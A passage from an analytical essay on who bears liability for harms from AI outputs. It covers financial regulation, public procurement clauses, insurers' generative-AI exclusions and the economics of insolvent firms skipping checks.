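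Reed and colleagues think regulators assume too much about a firm's ability to predict and control the risks of its work. A bank, for example, may never learn of risks that arose earlier in the AI supply chain. Reed and colleagues conclude that firms have regulatory liability for risks they can neither understand nor control.

They add that this can discourage firms from looking for problems. A bank that monitors its lending system closely and finds bias has produced evidence against itself, perhaps under both data protection and financial rules, while one that monitors less can more plausibly claim that it did not know.

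Reed and colleagues' case is strong for faults that only a supplier can see, but weaker for the decision to use a system. A bank that cannot find out how an AI agent will treat customers in arrears can leave those decisions to people. The rules are also less harsh in practice than they look. As Reed and colleagues acknowledge, regulators often go easier on firms that followed their guidance, and find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. In effect, firms must do more than take reasonable care, but they are far from having to guarantee that nothing goes wrong.

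Keeping the bank responsible can also improve its contracts. FCA rules require a firm to ensure that outsourcing providers disclose serious problems, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that these rules led providers to offer special terms for financial firms. The same pressure might work on AI developers, although Reed and colleagues expect them to resist making promises about actions they cannot predict.

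The FCA's Mills Review (2026), on the long-term effects of AI on retail finance, warns of a "potential gap" between the results of AI decisions and regulators' ability to identify who is responsible (quoted in Reed and colleagues). Earlier FCA documents had suggested that a firm could not excuse a bad result by pointing to the AI's autonomy, but according to Reed and colleagues, the review leaves that question to a future reform of liability rules. The review also calls for records of what an AI agent did, on whose authority and with what result, and recommends that the FCA use its own AI agents to supervise firms.

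Parliament has also allowed the Treasury to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The supplier itself must then assess its risks every year and take part in tests and incident exercises. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected the first designations of major AI providers by the end of the year. Designation would help regulators see risks that no single bank can see, such as many banks' agents making the same mistake because they use the same model. It would not compensate customers who received bad advice. Foreign governments may also object to British supervision of their companies.

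Reed and colleagues suggest that, where rules require reasonable care, an AI system should be judged by whether it performed at least as well as a human would have in the same situation. Applying this test to compensation as well would remove the oddity that an outsider can lose protection when a firm replaces an employee with software.

### Governments as buyers

A government that buys AI can use its contracts to impose some duties that the law doesn't yet require. In March 2025, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated voluntary model clauses for buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Under the full version, the supplier promises to deliver a system that meets requirements modelled on the AI Act, to hand over documentation, to allow audits, and to help the public body explain the system's decisions to the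 people they affect. Each side also covers the other against certain claims over the data it supplied, such as copyright or privacy claims.

The city that bought the benefits system could use these clauses now, rather than wait until December 2027, to get an explanation for the woman who received no payments. The clauses leave general liability, payment and acceptance of the work to the main contract. If that contract caps liability at a low amount, the city may learn what went wrong and still recover very little.

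The US federal government has focused on the content of model outputs. A July 2025 executive order, followed by White House budget office guidance that December, requires agencies to include two principles, ideological neutrality and truthfulness, in new contracts for language models. Truthfulness applies to answers to factual questions and includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. If a vendor breaks the contract terms on these principles and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

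As written, this goes further than commercial suppliers' standard terms, which do not guarantee accuracy at all. But the order's terms are better suited to removing a bad model than to covering losses from a bad report. One invented load test would hardly show that a model failed to give priority to the truth, and the order provides no compensation for anyone harmed by a false answer.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, proposed a broader clause. The contractor would be responsible for compliance by the AI companies behind its product, and the clause would override conflicting terms of service. This would be simpler for the government, which could pursue the company it had hired. But a small contractor might have to promise the government things that its own AI supplier had refused to promise. It would then have to persuade the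 supplier to accept the government's terms, as cloud companies did for banks, or bear the liability for those promises itself.

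## Insurance, ability to pay and the incentive to check

A small contractor that promises the government more than its AI supplier promised in return may not have the money to pay the difference. Suppose a court orders the footbridge consultancy to pay the walker £400,000, but the firm has only £150,000 and no insurance. It becomes insolvent, and she gets at most £150,000, probably less, because she must share it with the firm's other creditors. If the consultancy is a limited company, its directors do not normally have to pay the rest.

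An indemnity has the same weakness. Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* points out that a tool vendor may promise to cover its customers' losses without having insurance to fund the promise. If the vendor also has little money of its own, even a carefully drafted indemnity is worth very little.

### Which policy would pay?

Most businesses that insure against liability buy several policies, each for a different kind of claim.

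| Policy | What it normally covers | Where it usually stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General liability | Injury to people and damage to property; in the United States, also defamation and similar wrongs | Purely financial loss and professional advice |
| Professional indemnity | Losses that a firm's careless professional work causes to clients and others | Refunds of fees, and promises stricter than reasonable care |
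| Technology errors and omissions | Claims against a company over technology it supplies | Firms that only use the technology |
| Cyber | Hacking, ransomware and data breaches | Injury, defamation and losses from false outputs |

The consultancy would claim on its professional indemnity policy, because it gave advice for a fee. Unless its terms exclude this, the policy covers a careless report whether the engineer made the mistake herself or accepted it from a drafting product. But the insurer is least likely to cover the strict promises that clients would most like from a firm using AI. If the consultancy had guaranteed to the council that every test in the report took place, it might have to pay for breaking that guarantee out of its own funds.

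The consultancy could not easily turn to a technology policy instead. Honigman explains that insurers write these policies for companies that supply technology, and often exclude losses from hallucinations even for those companies. Cyber insurance typically doesn't cover bodily injury or financial loss from a hallucination either, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*, which summarises a report by the broker Gallagher Re.

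Which policy applies can also depend on how the claimant presents the case. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* calls this "classification risk". If a hiring tool rejects women, an applicant's discrimination claim probably falls under the employer's employment practices policy, while the employer's own claim that the software was defective falls under the vendor's technology policy. Each insurer can argue that the other policy should cover the loss. Even insurers avoid saying publicly which policies apply. A September report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM, described in Hinton's *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026), lists harm to others from a defective output as one of four AI scenarios and says that each engages different policies, without identifying them.

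Underwriters, who decide what risks an insurer accepts and at what price, take wrong professional advice seriously. It had the highest overall score of the four AI scenarios analysed in a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in London. About 58% of those who answered on it thought such a loss might reach the policy's full limit, although 89% thought firms were managing the risk adequately. These figures are educated guesses, because no scenario drew more than 19 responses and the association says claims data are lacking. The association also compares relying on AI with relying on junior staff for legal research or tax calculations, and thinks the difference may be one of scale.

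### Why insurers have begun to exclude AI

Until recently most insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers covered it by default, a practice known as "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives an example of why this worries insurers. A badly calibrated vision system on a production line can pass an entire defective run before anybody notices, so one error leads to thousands of identical claims.

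An insurer needs a much larger reserve if its clients' claims are likely to arrive together. Suppose it covers 1,000 consultancies, each with a 1% chance of a £1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, it should expect about ten a year, and the chance of more than 20 is well below 1%, so a reserve of £20 million will nearly always be enough. But if all the firms use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, each year has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average cost is still £10 million a year, but the insurer now needs £1 billion to be sure of paying.

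The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the wording that most American general liability insurers build on. In January 2026, it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for injury, property damage, defamation and similar wrongs "arising out of" generative AI. Form CG 40 48 removes only the cover for defamation and similar wrongs, and CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage from a company's products and finished work.

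The definition in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, is wide and covers any machine-learning system trained on data that can create "content or responses". It clearly includes a drafting product, and an insurer could argue that it also includes the vision system, since that system's output of "pass" is a response.

The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer may be able to refuse the whole claim, even if human mistakes contributed more. Since a company usually can't avoid liability by showing that AI was involved, it could be liable for a loss that its insurer refuses to cover because of the AI.

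The ISO forms apply to general liability, so a greater risk for a consultancy is the "absolute" exclusion that the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced in 2025 for professional and directors' policies. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it excludes claims over any use of AI and over a failure to identify other people's AI-generated content. K&L Gates filed citations from another firm without knowing that AI had generated them. A law firm in that position could lose its cover under this wording even if it had not used AI itself.

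It is hard to tell how many businesses have these exclusions. An insurer files an exclusion so that it can use it in a particular state, and may then attach it to every policy there or to none. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 records of AI exclusions in American state filings up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed exclusions by April. These figures are not enough to support the headline of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

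Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, said in the same article that no leading court case had yet dealt with the exclusions. She also expected some insurers to hold back from using them, because a policy that excludes AI is less attractive when almost every business uses AI. Insurers may prefer to charge more for the risk.

### Specialist policies and who buys them

A few insurers sell the cover that others are removing. Araullo (2026), in *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*, describes Armilla, an AI-only insurance agency that sells policies at Lloyd's of London with the backing of Swiss Re and other insurers. Its 2025 policy covered claims over a tool that performed worse than Armilla had expected after assessing it, which is narrower than the insurance against hallucinations that the press described. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich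 Re has sold similar cover that pays if a system's performance falls below an agreed level.

Suppose the drafting product invented a test in one draft out of 50 when the insurer assessed it. If the rate is still the same, the product is performing as expected, and a policy of this kind would probably not pay for the footbridge. If the rate rises to one draft in ten after an update, the policy would pay. It makes sense for an insurer to sell such a policy, because the insurer can measure an error rate in advance. But the firm still bears the cost of the errors it already knew to expect, which are also the ones that checking is meant to catch.

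Other insurers put AI cover back into ordinary professional policies under defined conditions. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, also report that premiums may come to depend on how well a firm governs its use of AI.

Few companies seem to have bought AI-specific insurance. Erin Kenneally, whom Hinton interviewed in November for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026), says that "most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies" and that many have lost cover anyway through exclusions. Her company aims to sell underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risks, so she has an interest in the market's growth, but Honigman also describes uptake as limited.

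Data on claims are nearly as scarce. In a survey by the broker Gallagher, reported by Insurance News, one in five insurance professionals said that a client had suffered a loss or made a claim because of AI in the past year, and just over half of the claims were fully covered. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, which found that businesses that merely use AI barely appear in the data yet. Disputes like those over Deloitte's reports may help explain this, because when a firm refunds part of its fee, there is no lawsuit and usually no insurance claim.

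A claimant who manages to bring a claim against the developer may also find that it has too little insurance. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as the litigation it faced might require. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead, and Anthropic is reportedly using its own funds for part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

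### When it pays to skip a check

A firm's ability to pay also affects how much care it takes to prevent harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident with a $100,000 liability the same as one with a $30,000 liability, because they lose everything in both cases.

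The argument is easy to put in symbols. A firm spends *x* on checks, and *p(x)* is the chance of harm, which falls as *x* rises. The harm costs *H*, but nobody can make the firm pay more than *A*. The firm will choose *x* to minimise

*x* + *p(x)* × min(*H*, *A*),

where min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the two amounts. For everyone together, the best choice is the one that minimises *x* + *p(x)* × *H*. The two choices can differ whenever *A* is less than *H*.

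Suppose a false report would cause £10 million of harm, and a check costing £100,000 would cut the chance of a false report from 2% to 0.5%.

| | Expected cost without the check | Expected cost with the check | Value of the check to the firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The firm must pay for all the harm | £200,000 | £150,000 | £150,000 |
| The firm pays at most £1 million | £20,000 | £105,000 | £15,000 |

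A fully liable firm makes the check because spending £100,000 saves it £150,000, but a firm that can lose only £1 million skips it because the check would save it only £15,000. The check becomes worthwhile once a firm stands to lose about £6.7 million (£100,000 ÷ 0.015).

The calculation is the same whether the firm has only £1 million or has a contract that caps its liability at that amount. Dari Mattiacci (2003) treats limited assets and liability caps as versions of the same problem, and adds that the effect depends on the type of precaution. For example, the consultancy might recommend letting only 20 people onto the bridge at a time, which would halve the possible harm to £5 million without making a collapse less likely. This would save a fully liable firm £100,000 in expected damages (2% of £5 million), but would save nothing for a firm that pays at most £1 million, because a collapse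 would still cost it £1 million.

Having little at stake can also lead a firm to accept work it should refuse. If a job would bring everyone involved a total benefit of £60,000 before counting accidents, the firm with £1 million at stake has reason to take it, because its expected liability is only £20,000. But the job does more harm than good, because the £60,000 benefit is less than both the expected harm without the check (£200,000) and the total cost with it (£150,000).

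The problem is less severe if a firm is liable only for carelessness, as a consultancy usually is. Shavell points out that a careful firm then owes nothing, so checking removes all of its expected liability. A firm with £6 million to lose would save £120,000 by checking under this rule, so it would check. If it were liable regardless of fault, checking would remove only part of its expected liability and save it £90,000. The firm with £1 million to lose would still skip the check under the carelessness rule, because it would save only £20,000.

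The model leaves out reputation and professional discipline, which probably matter more to many firms than damages do. It also applies mainly to expensive checks. If the check cost £10,000, even the firm with £1 million at stake would make it. Looking up a citation or asking for the record of a load test costs far less, so a low cap does little to explain why firms fail to do it. The cap better explains why a firm does not pay a second engineer to repeat the calculations.

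### What an informed client can buy

A defender of liability caps can reply that the client will not let the firm skip a worthwhile check. Suppose the client would suffer all £10 million of the harm, and the contract caps the firm's liability at £1 million. The client would bear the other £9 million, so the check is worth £135,000 to it (1.5% of £9 million). The check costs the firm £85,000, after deducting the £15,000 it saves in expected liability. If the client pays an extra £110,000 for the check, both are £25,000 better off. If the client instead knows there will be no check, it will pay £135,000 less for the report, so the firm would lose more than it saved by skipping the check.

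This reply is a good one where the client knows the risk and can tell whether the firm has made the check. If it can't tell, the firm can take the extra £110,000 and skip the check, which is another reason for a contract to require dated records. A client may also ask for proof that somebody can pay. According to EPIC's *Beyond the Sandbox* (2026), a broker's guide, most large buyers of AI products are starting to require vendors to carry technology and cyber insurance. Honigman warns that if the vendor's policy excludes hallucinations, an insurance certificate is not enough, and adding the client to the policy as an insured party does not help either.

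The reply fails when the harm falls on outsiders. If the £10 million consists of injuries to people on the bridge, the client gains from the check only to the extent that it might be liable itself. The outsiders would gain £135,000 between them, but they do not know about the report and take no part in the negotiations. Even if they did, each would be better off letting the others pay for the check. The contract's cap does not bind them, but the firm's lack of money limits what they can collect just as effectively. A large company can also reduce what they can collect by giving its riskiest work to a subsidiary with few assets.

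### When several companies control the risk

Lawyers and economists often say that whoever controls a risk should bear it. The economic reason is that a company that has to pay for a harm will take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. Morgan Lewis's division of responsibility for work product follows this principle.

The rule is harder to apply when several companies can reduce the same risk. The developer can train its model to invent fewer facts, the tool vendor can make its product compare each draft with the user's notes, and the consultancy can ask for the test records. If the consultancy bears the whole loss, the other two have little financial reason to act, even if they could prevent the error for a few pence a report.

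Dividing the loss does not solve this. Suppose the consultancy and the vendor can both pay in full, and each must bear half of the £10 million. The £100,000 check is then worth only £75,000 to each, so neither has enough reason to pay for it alone. They could negotiate to share the cost, but a vendor with thousands of customers will not negotiate over each report.

A better rule makes a company liable for the whole loss if it skipped a reasonable precaution of its own. The consultancy and the vendor then each have a reason to check, whatever the other does. The rule requires courts to know what each company should have done, which is difficult while the technology and the standards are changing. It also leaves the walker with nothing if every company was careful.

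The control rule works best when applied to one precaution at a time, by identifying who could have taken that precaution most cheaply. For one false sentence, this may be a different party for each of three precautions. A company that controls a precaution but has no money still has too little reason to take it, so the rule must come with some way of ensuring that the company can pay damages.

### Joint liability, compulsory insurance and funds

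One such way is joint and several liability. An injured person could claim her whole loss from any company liable for it, as she can under the EU's product liability directive. If the consultancy and the vendor are both liable for the walker's £400,000 loss and the consultancy has only £150,000, she can get the rest from the vendor. The vendor then has a reason to ask whether its customers are insured. But a solvent company may have to pay for an insolvent one's carelessness, so it might stop selling to small firms.

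Under ordinary rules, it can be hard to prove how much each company contributed. Hilbert suggests borrowing from Superfund, the American law on cleaning up pollution. On his account, it makes each polluter liable for its share and requires any polluter that disagrees to produce the evidence. This would suit AI supply chains in one respect, because the companies, rather than the walker, hold the records. But a model's share in a false sentence is harder to measure than barrels of waste.

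Legislators could also require firms to buy liability insurance, as they require drivers to. Without this requirement, a firm with little money has a weak motive to buy enough cover. If a firm with £1 million insures against a £10 million liability, nine-tenths of the premium pays for losses it would never have borne. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that the effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether insurers can see how careful their customers are.

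Suppose the firm must buy cover for the full £10 million, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. If the insurer can see whether the firm makes the £100,000 check, it charges £50,000 a year with the check and £200,000 without it. Checking then saves the firm £150,000 in premiums, as much as it would save in expected damages if it could pay for all the harm itself. But if the insurer can't see whether the firm checks, it charges the same either way, and the firm gains nothing by checking. Outsiders would be compensated, but the firm would have even less reason to prevent the harm than when it was uninsured.

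AI insurance currently seems closer to the second case. The Lloyd's Market Association says insurers are remote from their customers' use of AI and collect little data on it. Insurers could learn more by sampling a firm's records of its checks, but a firm that keeps records only to satisfy an insurer may keep them badly.

Shavell's alternative is to let only firms with enough assets do the work. This doesn't weaken the motive to take care, and may be better than compulsory insurance if insurers cannot see what firms do. But it shuts out small firms, including some whose work does more good than harm. A duty to insure can also shut out a firm that cannot afford the premium, so Shavell concludes that the best requirement may be for less than the full possible harm.

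A duty to insure is also useless if insurers exclude AI from the policies that satisfy it, so legislators or professional regulators would have to restrict those exclusions too. Solicitors in England, for example, must carry at least £2 million of cover on terms that limit what the insurer can exclude. Insurers might respond by charging more or leaving the market, particularly if they fear thousands of claims at once.

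Governments could deal with that fear by paying for the largest losses. A report by AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, compares AI with terrorism, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. After the attacks of September 2001 caused more than $40 billion of insured losses, insurers restricted their cover until governments agreed to share the risk. AIUC's scenario for an AI catastrophe involves about $100 billion of direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The figure is not a forecast, and AIUC has a commercial interest in such warnings. If governments promised this support for free, they would create the problem Shavell describes, because the companies causing the risk would no longer bear its largest costs.

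A compensation fund would be most useful to people who have no one to sue, such as the walker in the version of the story where everyone was careful. Hilbert's two models are a common pool that nuclear operators pay into and an American fund for people with vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on every dose. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. Hilbert proposes such funds as an addition to liability for fault, which seems right because a flat levy doesn't reward careful companies. A levy on each AI output would also be the same for a birthday message as for a bridge report, unless the rate varied with the use.

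The comparison with vaccines is weakest on causation. A vaccine has a limited number of known side effects, so officials can list them and presume that the vaccine caused any that appear soon after a dose. A false sentence can cause almost any kind of loss, usually only because somebody believed it. A fund for such losses would have to find out who read the sentence and what they did as a result, which is much of what a court would do.
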